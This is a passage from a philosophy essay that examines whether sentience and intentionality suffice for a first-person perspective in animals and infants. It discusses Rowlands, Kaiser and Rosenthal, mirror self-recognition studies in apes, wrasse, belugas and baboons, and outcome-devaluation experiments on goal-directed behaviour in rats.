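Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, uses richer examples and draws a bolder conclusion. He starts from John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself" as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Most philosophers think this requires *reflective* self-awareness, in which a creature thinks about itself or its own mental states, as when it recognises its body in a mirror. Rowlands thinks there is little evidence of this in most animals, but that many have pre-reflective self-awareness, and that this is the kind that matters.

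Rowlands gives the idea more content than Zahavi does. Suppose you go into a meeting room and look for somewhere to sit. You notice that a chair is empty but perhaps not what colour it is, because your goal makes its emptiness stand out. The chair also looks like something to sit on only because you have a certain sort of body, and it wouldn't if you were twelve inches tall or had four legs. Rowlands argues that although you aren't thinking about your goal or your legs, you are aware of both *in* seeing the chair as you do.

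His example with animals is a dog that sees, some way off, another dog it has met before. How it reacts depends on how the earlier meeting went, so it must remember something. Rowlands attributes to it at least the content *this is familiar*. That differs from *I have seen this dog before*, which includes a thought about oneself. He then defines pre-reflective awareness by the relation between such contents. A mental act counts as pre-reflective self-awareness if and only if:

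- its content includes no representation of the creature itself, and
- any individual that had this act, and could also think about its own mental states, would have to have a state that does represent itself, or at least be disposed to have one.

The dog's memory passes the test because, if the dog could think about itself, finding the other dog familiar would guarantee that it was ready to think *I have seen this dog before*.

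The definition is ingenious, but it describes what the dog would be aware of if it had abilities it lacks. A viewer could work out from a photograph of a valley where the photographer stood, even though the photographer is not in the picture. Similarly, the dog's memory may depend on the dog's own past without containing any awareness of itself, which is how Baker treated "danger in that direction". The definition also doesn't mention feeling, so the forager's unfelt registering of a seed within reach would satisfy it, since a forager able to think about itself would be ready to think *I can get that*. Rowlands avoids this result only because he discusses conscious acts throughout.

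That restriction brings Rowlands close to Baker. He concludes that personhood extends as far as "experiencing as", such as seeing a chair as a place to sit or hearing a sound as a bark. These experiences are felt and are about something, so an animal that has them meets both of Baker's conditions, and Rowlands has not shown that intentionality is dispensable. He does say at one point that *any* conscious experience includes awareness of the "I" who has it, and gives pain as an example, because being in pain is not separate from being aware of it. On that argument the basker would be self-aware too, but this is Zahavi's argument again and is open to the same reply.

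Rowlands needs pre-reflective awareness mainly to explain what unites many mental states into one mental life. The thoughts that the sky is blue, that it will rain later, that I will take the boat, and that I will go snorkelling early might all be mine, or two might be mine and two yours. Rowlands argues that a further thought that these four belong together could not unite them, because it would also have to belong to the same mind, which raises the same problem again. Pre-reflective awareness avoids this problem, he argues, because it is already part of each experience.

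Rowlands argues convincingly against the further thought, but his own solution explains too little. If seeing a chair and hearing a bell each include an awareness of a subject, we still need to know what makes it the same subject. The patchwork animal, whose warmth never bears on its search for seeds, raises this difficulty. Rowlands's seeing-as handles it rather better than his account of unity does, because an animal that sees things in the light of its goals has felt states that bear on what it pursues. Baker's two conditions lack this connection.

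Baker could accept everything Rowlands says about the dog and still deny that it is a person. On her theory, a person also needs a remote capacity for the robust stage of the first-person perspective, and a unified mental life doesn't supply that. Rowlands acknowledges that some philosophers deny that unity is enough for personhood.

### Whether the subject is more than a location

Kaiser uses Zahavi's idea to criticize Baker's rudimentary stage. In 2012 Baker called the rudimentary perspective "simply the default location of the subject". Kaiser objects that this describes an individual who merely happens to be at the origin. When a dog sees a stick to its left, the stick appears as being to *its* left, and the dog doesn't first see a stick to the left of some animal and then find out which animal. Kaiser thinks that appearing this way is what makes the perspective first-personal, and he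 suggests that Baker drop the words "first-person" if she means to leave this feature out.

He has found a real gap. A camera on a tripod records the world from a location, and things in front of it are to the left or right of the lens, but it has no first-person perspective. So location can't be what gives the dog one. Baker later calls the missing feature a first-personal "origin", but that phrase doesn't explain it.

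Kaiser says that a subject must recognise that the individual at the origin is itself. "Recognise" is an odd word here, because Perry could recognise that he was the messy shopper only after failing to, and Kaiser insists that the dog could not fail. If the recognition is a real achievement, newborns may lack it, and Kaiser would be asking for more than Baker did. If it is only the implicit for-me-ness that comes with any experience, requiring it adds nothing to sentience.

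A baby's perception takes account of its own body, unlike a camera's pictures. According to Reichlin, babies in their first hours react more strongly when an experimenter touches their cheek than when they touch it themselves. At four months they reach for objects within their grasp but hesitate when reaching further would upset their balance. But Reichlin describes the body-scheme behind this as subpersonal, meaning that it works below the level of experience, and a well-designed robot might hesitate at the same distance without experiencing anything. The findings support Kaiser's claim that an active subject is more than a location, but they don't show that the baby feels itself to be an active subject.

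Baker would answer that she was talking about the location of a *conscious* subject, and the camera fails because it feels nothing. This is right, but it doesn't connect feeling with location. The patchwork animal is conscious and has a location, yet the things around it don't appear to it as on its left or right, because it doesn't experience them. The best reply to Kaiser's complaint is to require that some of the animal's experiences be of the things it acts on, which is stricter than Baker's requirement. Kaiser also keeps intentionality, since he offers for-me-ness as a supplement to DeGrazia's account of bodily self-awareness, which includes an animal's awareness of its own agency.

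### Does all experience involve self-awareness?

Zahavi and Kaiser both rely on the claim that every experience involves self-awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of pre-reflective self-awareness is much more widely accepted than it was twenty years ago, and criticism of it has also grown. Some critics doubt that the claim holds for infants, or for disordered and altered states like those Ludwig discusses. Others, including Bermúdez, suspect that people produce the sense of owning their experiences by reflecting on them.

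Gallagher and Zahavi answer that they never meant for-me-ness to be an extra ingredient. They argue that if it is only the non-inferential awareness one has of an experience in having it, it is far from obvious that any experience lacks it. They describe their claim as being as "deflationary" as the critics would want, meaning that it commits them to very little. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also limits what the claim can add to sentience. Higgins (2020), in *The We in Me*, describes minimal selfhood as awareness of the fact of being conscious, which doesn't include awareness of oneself as an experiencer. On that description, an animal could have a minimal self without being aware of itself in any ordinary sense.

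Uriah Kriegel defends a bolder version that goes back to Brentano. He holds that when someone hears a tone, a single mental state represents both the tone and the hearing of it. If he is right, every experience is about at least itself, so any sentient animal also has intentionality, even if all it feels is a pain that is about nothing else. But a feeling of warmth that represented itself would not help a basking animal turn towards the sun, so Baker's second condition would still add something to her first.

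Millière (2019), in *Self in Mind*, sorts these positions by whether "self-consciousness" means consciousness of one's experience or consciousness of oneself as oneself. In either sense, the claim that all experience involves self-consciousness can be minimal or substantive. Millière finds the minimal versions plausible but thinks people should state them without the word "self-consciousness", which has too many meanings. He argues that the substantive versions, which add a distinct feature to every experience, lack adequate support. He classes Zahavi's claim about awareness of experience as minimal and Kriegel's as substantive. If he is right, Zahavi's claim, in its minimal form, gives Baker no reason to change her first condition, and it leaves open whether a creature that meets only that condition has a standpoint on the world.

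Millière does think that consciousness of oneself as oneself is pervasive in ordinary human experience, though not necessarily so. One source is feeling sensations in one's own body. A more pervasive one is perceiving from a spatial perspective, which ordinarily makes people conscious of themselves, without concepts, as located at its origin. This bears on Baker more directly than for-me-ness does. If perception works the same way in dogs, a dog watching a stick fly over its head is aware of itself as the one the stick flew over, and Baker was wrong to think that awareness of oneself as oneself requires language. The line between her two stages would need redrawing, but her two conditions could stay, because the fact that this awareness ordinarily accompanies a perspective doesn't show that an animal must have it to have a perspective.

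## Objections that the two conditions ask too little

Some philosophers and psychologists think a creature has no first-person perspective unless it is aware of itself in some way. They would say that a dog may feel its sore paw and want the stick but still lack concepts, a representation of itself, awareness of its own mental states or the ability to recognise its own face. Baker also required some of these, but only for the robust first-person perspective.

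### Concepts and language

Kaiser summarises an argument from concepts, which holds that animals are not self-aware because self-awareness requires "I"-thoughts, and these require a concept of oneself and therefore language. Baker accepted this, so long as "self-aware" means being at the robust stage. Bermúdez objected that, if so, nobody could learn to say "I". John McDowell's premise in *Mind and World* (1994) is harder to confine to the robust stage. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that conceptual thinking "brings both the world and the self into view", and that creatures without concepts have no self-consciousness.

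Baker agreed with McDowell about the self, but she held that a dog at the rudimentary stage perceives sticks and hedges without having concepts of them. If McDowell is right that perceiving the world also requires concepts, the dog perceives no objects, and there is no rudimentary stage for the two conditions to define. Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, which threatens the second condition, intentionality, in a similar way.

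To keep half of McDowell's claim, Baker needs a reason why thinking of oneself requires language but seeing a stick does not. In her 2013 book she argued that a concept is something one can apply correctly or incorrectly, and that only a public language sets the standard for correctness. But a dog that runs to the hedge, finds no stick and turns back seems to have made a mistake and corrected it without help. Baker could answer that the dog was wrong about where the stick was, which is different from misapplying the concept of a stick. That answer lets her keep the rudimentary stage, but it weakens her argument, because the possibility of making mistakes no longer shows that a creature needs language.

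DeGrazia rejected the assumption that self-awareness is all or nothing. He thought that it comes in degrees and in several forms, and that people had often denied this to keep a sharp line between humans and other animals. Their motive is irrelevant to whether the argument works, but he is right to object to its first step, which equates self-awareness with "I"-thoughts. Even if every later step holds, the argument shows only that animals lack the sort of self-awareness that "I" expresses.

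The argument still leaves Baker with a problem of wording. "First person" is a grammatical term for "I" and "we", so if a dog can't think "I", it is fair to ask what makes its perspective first-personal. Baker could hardly follow Kaiser's advice to drop the label, because on her theory a newborn needs a first-person perspective to be a person.

A better reason to keep the label applies to dogs as well as babies. A map can show anybody that a stick lies north of a dog. The dog sees the stick as to the left, which a speaker would express with "to my left". "First-person" is a reasonable name for information in that form, even if the creature that has it cannot think about itself. But the name is then no longer evidence that a baby's perspective is a simpler version of thinking "I".

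### Information about oneself and representing oneself

Musholt (2012), in *Self-consciousness and intersubjectivity*, says more exactly what the dog may lack. She accepts that perception contains a lot of information about the perceiver. A person's body hides part of the scene in front of her, the scene streams past as she walks, and an apple looks within reach, where no question can arise about whose reach it is. But Musholt holds that such information merely concerns the subject, while self-consciousness requires a state that represents the subject.

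Musholt takes the distinction from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A creature represents a fact *explicitly* if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. It represents the fact *implicitly* if it has no such state and conveys the fact only through how it uses its other states. Someone who says "it's raining" usually means that it is raining where she is, although no word in her sentence stands for the place. Musholt thinks the self is similarly missing from perception, because each creature perceives from only one body and doesn't need to keep track of whose body it is.

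Her example is a red lamp on a desk. To see the lamp and report on it, she has to represent only the lamp. To be aware that she is seeing it and not imagining it, she must also represent the seeing. To think that *she* is the one who sees it, she must represent herself as well.

Musholt thinks people need to do this when they contrast their own view with somebody else's. Suppose I can see a book on the table, but something blocks your view of it. Once I realise this, I have a use for the thought that *I* can see the book. She concludes that self-consciousness develops together with awareness of other minds.

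Musholt requires this for self-consciousness, not for having a perspective, and she cites Baker to support the distinction. The passage she quotes describes a merely conscious subject: "He does not represent himself in his perceptual field; he is its source." Her argument therefore counts against the two-condition criterion only if a first-person perspective has to include self-consciousness.

Musholt's account also helps Baker answer Kaiser's objection that a subject must be more than a location. A camera's pictures do not have the function of guiding the camera, but a dog's perceptions have the function of guiding its body from where it is, so the information in them is information for the dog. The unfeeling forager has states of this kind too, so Musholt's distinction does not replace the sentience condition.

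Musholt and Baker put the start of self-consciousness in different places, since the contrast with other minds may not need words. Some animals seem to represent others of their kind as seeing things, as a chimpanzee would if it took a banana because its rival couldn't see it. But the thought that its rival can't see the banana is enough to explain the theft, and the chimpanzee need not also think that it can see the banana itself. Awareness of other minds may therefore come before explicit representation of oneself.

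An animal may also represent its own body when no other animal is involved. Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, proposes testing whether the animal's choice depends on how a feature of its body, such as its width, compares with a constraint, such as the width of a gap. The comparison must affect the animal before it commits to a choice. A general preference for large holes would not count. Stronger evidence would come from an animal that inspected several openings but tried to push through only the one that fitted.

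An animal that allows for its own width apparently has a state whose function is to indicate that width. But it may not represent the body as itself, since a delivery driver can judge that her van will fit through a gate without taking herself to be the van. Khvatov also says that this level of awareness needs no concept of an "I". Baker's rudimentary stage therefore includes animals with different abilities. Some only see from a particular position, while others also allow for their own size. This is a reason to subdivide the stage, but not to exclude the animals that can do less, since they too perceive and act from where they are.

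### Awareness of one's own pain

On higher-order theories, Baker's first condition, sentience, already requires self-awareness, because a creature feels a pain only if it is aware of being in pain. Proponents start from the claim that many mental states are not conscious. Experimenters can show people a picture so briefly that they deny seeing it, although it affects what they do next. A natural explanation is that these people perceive the picture without being aware that they do.

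The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this awareness requires a creature to represent *itself* as being in the state, because a person can be aware that somebody else is in pain without feeling any. Some theorists, including David Rosenthal, take this representation to be a thought, while others take it to be more like a perception. On either view, every sentient creature represents itself.

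Baker cannot add the thought version of this theory to her own view. She held that dogs feel things and that thinking of oneself as oneself requires language. If feeling pain also required the thought that one is oneself in pain, dogs and newborn babies would feel no pain. Only creatures already at the robust stage would then meet the first condition, and no creature would be at the rudimentary stage.

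Baker's 2013 book mainly defends the robust stage against attempts to explain it away, so she could stay neutral about these theories in much of it. But her claim that newborns are persons required her to take a position on the theories, because it depends on newborns feeling something.

Carruthers denies felt experience to most animals and to infants on the grounds that they cannot think about their own mental states. According to Kaiser, he denies it to autistic people for the same reason. Kaiser, following Zahavi, considers this so absurd that it refutes the theory. That is a good argument about autistic people, since many of them can report that they are in pain. It is less decisive about animals, because whether animals feel anything is one of the questions a theory of consciousness should help answer. Still, most people are much surer that a scalded dog feels pain than they are of any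 theory of consciousness.

#### Rosenthal on animals

A higher-order theorist need not agree with Carruthers. In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) replies to Daniel Dennett, who thought that other animals are probably never in conscious states. For Dennett, a state is conscious only if it has certain effects, chiefly that the person can report it. Rosenthal answers that a report is only evidence of the awareness that makes a state conscious, and that a creature may have this awareness without being able to report anything. He concludes that many animals probably have conscious sensations but probably not conscious thoughts.

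Rosenthal's argument about sensations begins with infants, who have to learn that the sight of their mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and that the look of a curved surface goes with a certain feel. No single sense can represent such a pairing, so he infers that infants have simple thoughts about which kinds of sensation go together. On his theory, these thoughts about their own sensations make the sensations conscious. Animals have to learn the same sorts of pairings, so the argument applies to them too.

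One objection is that the baby may be pairing its mother's face with her voice without thinking about its own sensations. Rosenthal replies that a baby has access to the face and voice only through the sensations they produce. This reply seems inadequate, because someone looking at a garden through a window sees it only through the glass, but can learn which flowers grow together without thinking about the glass.

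On Rosenthal's account, thoughts become conscious differently. Adults tell a child what she is thinking, and she learns to say "I think so" when she is inclined to assert something. In time she becomes aware of her thoughts without having to notice the inclination. An animal without language cannot go through this process.

An animal of the kind Rosenthal describes would meet Baker's criterion. It would feel its pains, and its beliefs and desires would be about things even though it was unaware of having them. But it could be aware of being in pain only if it could represent itself without language, and Baker held that thoughts of oneself as oneself require language. She would have to give up that view if she accepted Rosenthal's theory.

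Rosenthal also thinks that a state's usefulness comes almost entirely from what it represents, and that being conscious adds little or nothing. If so, a dog's pain would make it limp even if the dog felt nothing, and feeling would be a by-product of learning which sights go with which sounds. That would undermine the argument that natural selection must have connected feelings with behaviour, but not the proposal that an animal's feelings must help determine its goals. The proposal requires only that the pain the dog feels affects what it pursues, which can be true even if an unfelt pain would have had the same effect.

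As evidence that some animal states are conscious, Rosenthal cites an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. They tested three macaques that had lost the main visual area on the left side of the brain, which processes the right half of the visual field. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where an object had appeared, and on some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant nothing had appeared. They never chose "nothing" when the object was in the left half of the visual field. When it was in the right half, they chose "nothing" whenever they could, but mostly touched the correct place when that option was unavailable.

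Human patients with similar damage say that they see nothing and then guess correctly, a condition called blindsight. This comparison makes it reasonable to infer, as Rosenthal does, that the monkeys' vision was unconscious in the damaged half and conscious in the intact half. But the result does not particularly support the higher-order theory, because "nothing appeared" is an answer about the screen, which the monkeys could give without any thought about their own seeing.

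Tests of whether animals monitor their own certainty have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common version in which an animal sorts a stimulus into one of two categories and gets a large reward if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. It can also decline the trial for a small reward. Some birds, dolphins and primates, and children from about the age of four, decline in a way that suggests they know when they are unsure. But an animal might decline because it has learned to treat in-between stimuli as a third category, without judging its own state of mind.

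### The mark test

Gordon Gallup, an American psychologist, thought he could find out directly whether an animal knows itself. In the 1960s he noticed that most animals treat their reflection as another animal, threatening it or inviting it to play. *Simian Selves*, a history of this research, records that he saw one chimpanzee use the mirror to groom parts of its body it could not otherwise see. Kopp notes that animals of most species never explore themselves in this way, even after long exposure to mirrors.

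Gallup published his test in 1970, having tried it on four wild-born chimpanzees. It works as follows:

1. The chimpanzees live with a mirror until they have got used to it and begin to inspect themselves in it.
2. The experimenter anaesthetises them and paints red marks on their faces. The dye has no smell, and the marks are where the animals can't see them directly.
3. After they wake, the experimenter brings back the mirror and watches what they do.
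4. An animal passes if it uses the reflection to touch the mark on its own face, and does not touch that place when there is no mirror.

Gallup's chimpanzees guided their fingers to the marks. Human children begin to pass at 15 to 18 months, and most pass by 24 months.

#### Which animals pass

Researchers have since reported that some other great apes, dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies pass the mirror test, but most of those tested do not. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of individual great apes, elephants and magpies pass. The title of the 2006 report on elephants, "Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant", refers to only one animal. Gallup and his colleague James Anderson still held in 2020 that the evidence was conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to some degree,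 orangutans.

The beluga whale is the latest addition to the list. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings made in 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales took a lasting interest in the mirror and used it to view parts of their bodies. Trainers then marked these two with black lipstick. At other times they applied clear gloss or water instead, to rule out the feel of being marked as an explanation for the whales' behaviour.

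Whales can't touch their own heads, so a whale passed if it turned the marked place towards the mirror. One adult female passed one of the early tests. Since the researchers gave a series of tests, a single pass is weak evidence. The whales' self-inspection is more convincing.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, does much better than any of these animals. It lives on parasites it picks off other fish, which look like small brown specks. Kohda and colleagues report that 37 of 38 wrasses given a brown mark on the throat swam up to a mirror and then scraped their throats. They did not scrape without the mirror. When the mark was blue or green, none of ten fish scraped.

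Wrasse also pass the mirror test quickly. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection at first. All nine later made odd movements in front of it, as if to check whether the image moved with them. Within two hours, six had tried to scrape off the mark. Sogawa and colleagues argue that this is too fast for ordinary learning by association, so the fish must have had a sense of self before they met the mirror. But none of the fish scraped until they had finished their odd movements, and they may have learned what the image was by making them. Learning this way requires some awareness of their own movements, which is much less than a sense of self.

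#### What a pass shows

Gallup came to think that a chimpanzee that passes the mirror test is aware of its own mental states, and can probably attribute mental states to others and reflect on death. Baker thought that passing shows much less. In 2012 she called it "a step toward self-consciousness", and in her 2013 book she argued that the test sets too low a bar for the robust stage. On a reading that fits her view, the chimpanzee matches the movements it sees in the mirror with those it feels itself making, and so learns where the mark is. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes similarly argued in 1994 that a passing animal need only be able to use a new source of information about its body. In the same way, a driver can use a rear camera to reverse without having any thought about herself.

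Researchers used photographs to try to exclude this explanation, because a photograph doesn't move with the viewer. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a review, reports that wrasse with no experience of mirrors attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mark test, they attacked their own picture less. Kohda and colleagues add that when researchers combined one fish's head with another's body, whether the fish attacked depended on the face.

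A fish might leave its own picture alone merely because the face is familiar and has never harmed it. That explanation fits less well with another result, in which unmarked fish scraped their throats when they saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added to the throat, but not when the marked fish was a stranger.

Kohda and colleagues conclude that wrasse have a mental image of their own face and therefore private self-awareness. They define this as awareness of one's inner life, such as emotions and goals, as opposed to features that others can see. The conclusion does not follow from the experiments, because a face is a feature that others can see. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* acknowledges that the mark test leaves the question of private self-awareness open.

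A position between Gallup's and Baker's poses a greater threat to Baker. Boyle (2018), in *Mirror self‐recognition and self‐identification*, agrees that an animal can recognise itself without being aware of its own mental states. But she argues that bodily awareness alone is not enough, because the animal must also be capable of a thought like "that's me". Perry, seeing a messy shopper in a supermarket mirror, needs this thought before he will look in his own cart. If his change of behaviour is evidence that he has thought of himself as himself, a chimpanzee's reaching for its own brow seems to be evidence of the same thing.

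Baker could say that Perry also has a language to put the thought in, but the chimpanzee's behaviour calls into question whether such thoughts need language. Heyes's explanation, that the chimpanzee never has the thought, gives her a better defence. One objection to Heyes is that children's success in the mirror test seems to be associated with feelings such as embarrassment, which involve a view of oneself. Nobody has shown a similar association in fish.

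#### What a failure shows

Animals can fail the mirror test for reasons unrelated to self-awareness. Gorillas avoid staring at faces, and most failed the early tests, though Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed. Dogs take little interest in their reflection but have passed a version of the test that uses smell. Khvatov adds that some animals cannot reach the marked place, and that others may notice a mark without caring about it. The clearest example is the wrasse that ignored blue and green marks, since their species almost always passes with brown ones.

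Kohda and colleagues go further and propose that any animal able to use a mirror as a tool has probably recognised itself first. If so, octopuses might recognise themselves, because Bradford (2026) reports in *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror* that they can work out where something is from its reflection alone. But marmosets can also find hidden food with a mirror, and when researchers put chocolate cream on their heads, they tried to lick it off the reflection. Kohda and colleagues accept that the marmosets probably did not recognise their own faces. An animal can evidently learn to find things with a mirror without learning to recognise its own face.

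Failing the mirror test is informative when the animal cares about the mark. Ahmad (2025) introduces a controlled test on wild baboons by noting that most studies have been small, had no control condition and used captive animals. The researchers marked the baboons with a laser pointer instead of paint. According to Science News' *Wild baboons don't recognize themselves in a mirror*, the baboons pawed at the dot 64 per cent of the time when it was on a part of the body they could see. Of 51 baboons that looked in the mirror while the dot was on their face or ear, only one responded to it. Indifference to the dots therefore can't explain the result, although more experience with mirrors might have changed it.

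The baboons' failure therefore suggests that they did not connect the face in the mirror with their own, not that they lack a rudimentary first-person perspective. A baboon that paws at a spot of light on its arm is attending to the spot and trying to do something about it, and it does not have to work out whose arm it is.

Recognising oneself in a mirror may even depend on already having such a perspective. Kaiser argues that a chimpanzee can identify a reflection as its own only by comparing it with something it knows about itself, for instance that it is raising its arm. It has to know this by feeling its arm go up, because if it had learned it by identifying itself in another image, the same question would arise about that image.

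If this is right, passing the mark test cannot be a third condition for the rudimentary stage. Such a condition would also exclude most elephants and every baby too young to pass.

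## Testing for intentional behaviour in animals, from the 1980s to now

A baboon that paws at a spot of light on its arm seems to want the spot gone and to expect that pawing will remove it. Baker's second condition, intentionality, requires roughly these kinds of states. But a moth flying round a lamp can also seem to want something, and few people would say it has a plan. Applying the condition to animals requires deciding which behaviour is evidence of beliefs and desires. Some philosophers accept only speech as evidence, while others accept almost any behaviour that is easier to predict if we suppose the animal has them.

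### Davidson, Dennett and a position between them

Davidson set the strictest standard in "Rational Animals" (1982). He discussed a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and scratches at the trunk. Malcolm concluded that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak.

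Davidson supposed that the oak was also the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, or the reverse, and can say so, but nothing seems to settle the matter for the dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls this argument the "intensionality test", spelled with an s because it concerns how the truth of a belief report depends on the words in it.

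The entry lists two other arguments. The argument from holism is that having one belief about trees requires having others, for instance that trees grow and need soil, and the dog shows no sign of having them. Davidson's main argument is that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes understanding that it might be wrong, and that having this concept requires language. If a man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none, he is surprised. On Davidson's view, his surprise involves realising that his belief was false.

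On this reading, no animal or newborn baby has beliefs, so Baker's rudimentary stage would be empty, as it would be on McDowell's view of perception. This gives Baker a reason to reject the reading, but it doesn't show that Davidson was wrong. The oak example shows that English describes the dog's belief clumsily, but the dog could still have one. The main argument seems to confuse being wrong with knowing that one was wrong. The dog that finds no stick at the hedge and turns back corrects its mistake, but it needn't have beliefs about its own beliefs.

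In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley answers the argument from holism more directly. She accepts that an animal has reasons of its own only if those reasons are coherent and it can make mistakes. But she thinks an animal can meet both requirements within one context, such as finding food, even if it can't use what it knows there anywhere else. She calls these contexts "islands of practical rationality".

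Daniel Dennett went almost to the opposite extreme. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thought that if these predictions are reliably good, no further fact about its insides decides whether it really has beliefs. But he required any claim about an animal's beliefs to hold up against simpler "killjoy" explanations, as Jonathan Bennett explains in *Cognitive ethology*. A dog that whines at the table may want its owner to think it is hungry, it may only want the food, or it may want nothing and whine because whining has been rewarded before.

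On Dennett's reading, whether an animal has intentionality depends partly on how good the competing explanations are. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, criticised him for giving researchers too little experimental work to do. His reading also fits poorly with Baker's theory of persons, since it would be odd if when a person begins to exist depended on which description observers found most useful.

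*How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) starts from the idea that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, so neither a belief nor a desire explains any behaviour by itself. A cow standing at a gate may want the grass on the other side and expect the farmer to come, or it may want shade and expect nothing. Watching the cow for longer may not help, because any guess about what it wants can be made to fit its behaviour with a suitable guess about what it thinks. Experimenters can instead change either what the animal wants or what it thinks, and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

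### What Heyes and Dickinson required

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into a standard for experiments in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), a reply to the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. By this standard, we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it results from a desire for an outcome and an *instrumental belief*, a belief that the action brings about that outcome. Psychologists now usually call such behaviour goal-directed. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, the two classical criteria are that the action depends on the current value of the goal and on the causal link between the action and its result.

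This standard excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks could reach a food bowl only by moving away from it. They kept running towards it, and got food only about 30 per cent of the time. Allen and Bekoff suggested that this success rate might be enough to keep the chicks believing that approaching the bowl works.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a single pigeon, which had learned that a small light signalled food and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld food whenever it pecked. The light lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the light again and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If occasional success had sustained the pecking, food that came after a peck should have restarted it. Instead, the pigeon resumed pecking after food that came when it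 had *not* pecked, which is the opposite of what a bird acting on a belief about pecking would do.

In Baker's favourite example, a dog running to a stick is approaching something attractive, as the chicks were. Fetching might be goal-directed, but the running alone is poor evidence of it. DeGrazia's Labrador pawing at a doorknob is a better case, because doorknobs don't attract dogs and the movement makes sense only as a means to something else. But nobody checked whether she would have left the knob alone if she had lost interest in the hall.

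Allen and Bekoff also objected that an animal's behaviour might reveal a state with content even if the animal isn't using that content rationally. For example, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, or a bee a map of its surroundings, and these seem to be about prey and places. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state means something to the bee, and not just to the observer, unless the bee acts in a way that makes sense given that state. Appealing to evolution doesn't help, because a well-adapted reflex also looks sensible in the conditions in which it evolved. Researchers therefore have to test the animal in unusual conditions.

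Heyes and Dickinson are right about how to get evidence, but their standard is less plausible as an account of what intentionality is. A hungry newborn has a desire directed at milk, although it would fail every test of instrumental action. Heyes and Dickinson defended their criteria as practical and admitted that an animal may fail a test only because the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

### Making the food unpleasant

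Most experiments on the value of the goal use *outcome devaluation*. Christopher Adams, working with Dickinson, developed the procedure with rats at the beginning of the 1980s. In outline it goes like this:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter takes the lever away, gives the rat the same pellets to eat, and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and goes on liking them.
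3. Both groups return to the lever. Pressing it now produces nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The test is informative because the food is withheld at the end. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn by pressing that the lever now leads to something nasty. Because none arrive, pressing has never been followed by sickness or by a pellet the rat disliked. According to the older theory, food simply strengthens the habit of pressing, so the two groups should press equally. A rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever yields these pellets and that the pellets are bad.

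Rats with moderate training press a lever less once they have learned to dislike the food it delivers. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes an experiment in which a 30-second tone signalled when pressing a lever would produce food pellets. The rats pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most ten times a minute outside it. Different groups trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and the longest training included about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet. In every group, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

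Researchers can also lower the value of a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a liquid food. Before being tested, they drank for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour they had earned and on another day a different one. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just drunk the earned flavour. They had drunk similar amounts on both days, so being full doesn't explain the difference. The mice seem to have expected that particular flavour and not just food.

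These experiments partly answer Davidson's question about the oak. A mouse can't tell us how it thinks of its drink, but an experimenter can change the drink's value under one description and not another, and see whether the mouse's pressing changes accordingly. The method shows that there are facts about how the mouse represents its drink, though it will never show that the mouse thinks of it as the oldest drink in sight.

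How much a rat values a food or drink also depends on its past experience of consuming it. Heyes and Dickinson mention a study in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution. Making them thirsty instead of hungry changed how much they pressed only if they had previously had the chance to drink the solution while thirsty. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe a similar result in rat pups, which looked for food when hungry only if they had eaten while hungry before. On their account, pleasure in eating or drinking gives a goal its value. If so, what a rat feels helps decide what it pursues, a connection that Baker left out of her criterion.

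Passing the devaluation test doesn't show that the rat feels pleasure, because the imaginary forager, which has goals but no feelings, would pass it easily. Showing that the rat feels pleasure takes other kinds of evidence.

### When an action becomes a habit

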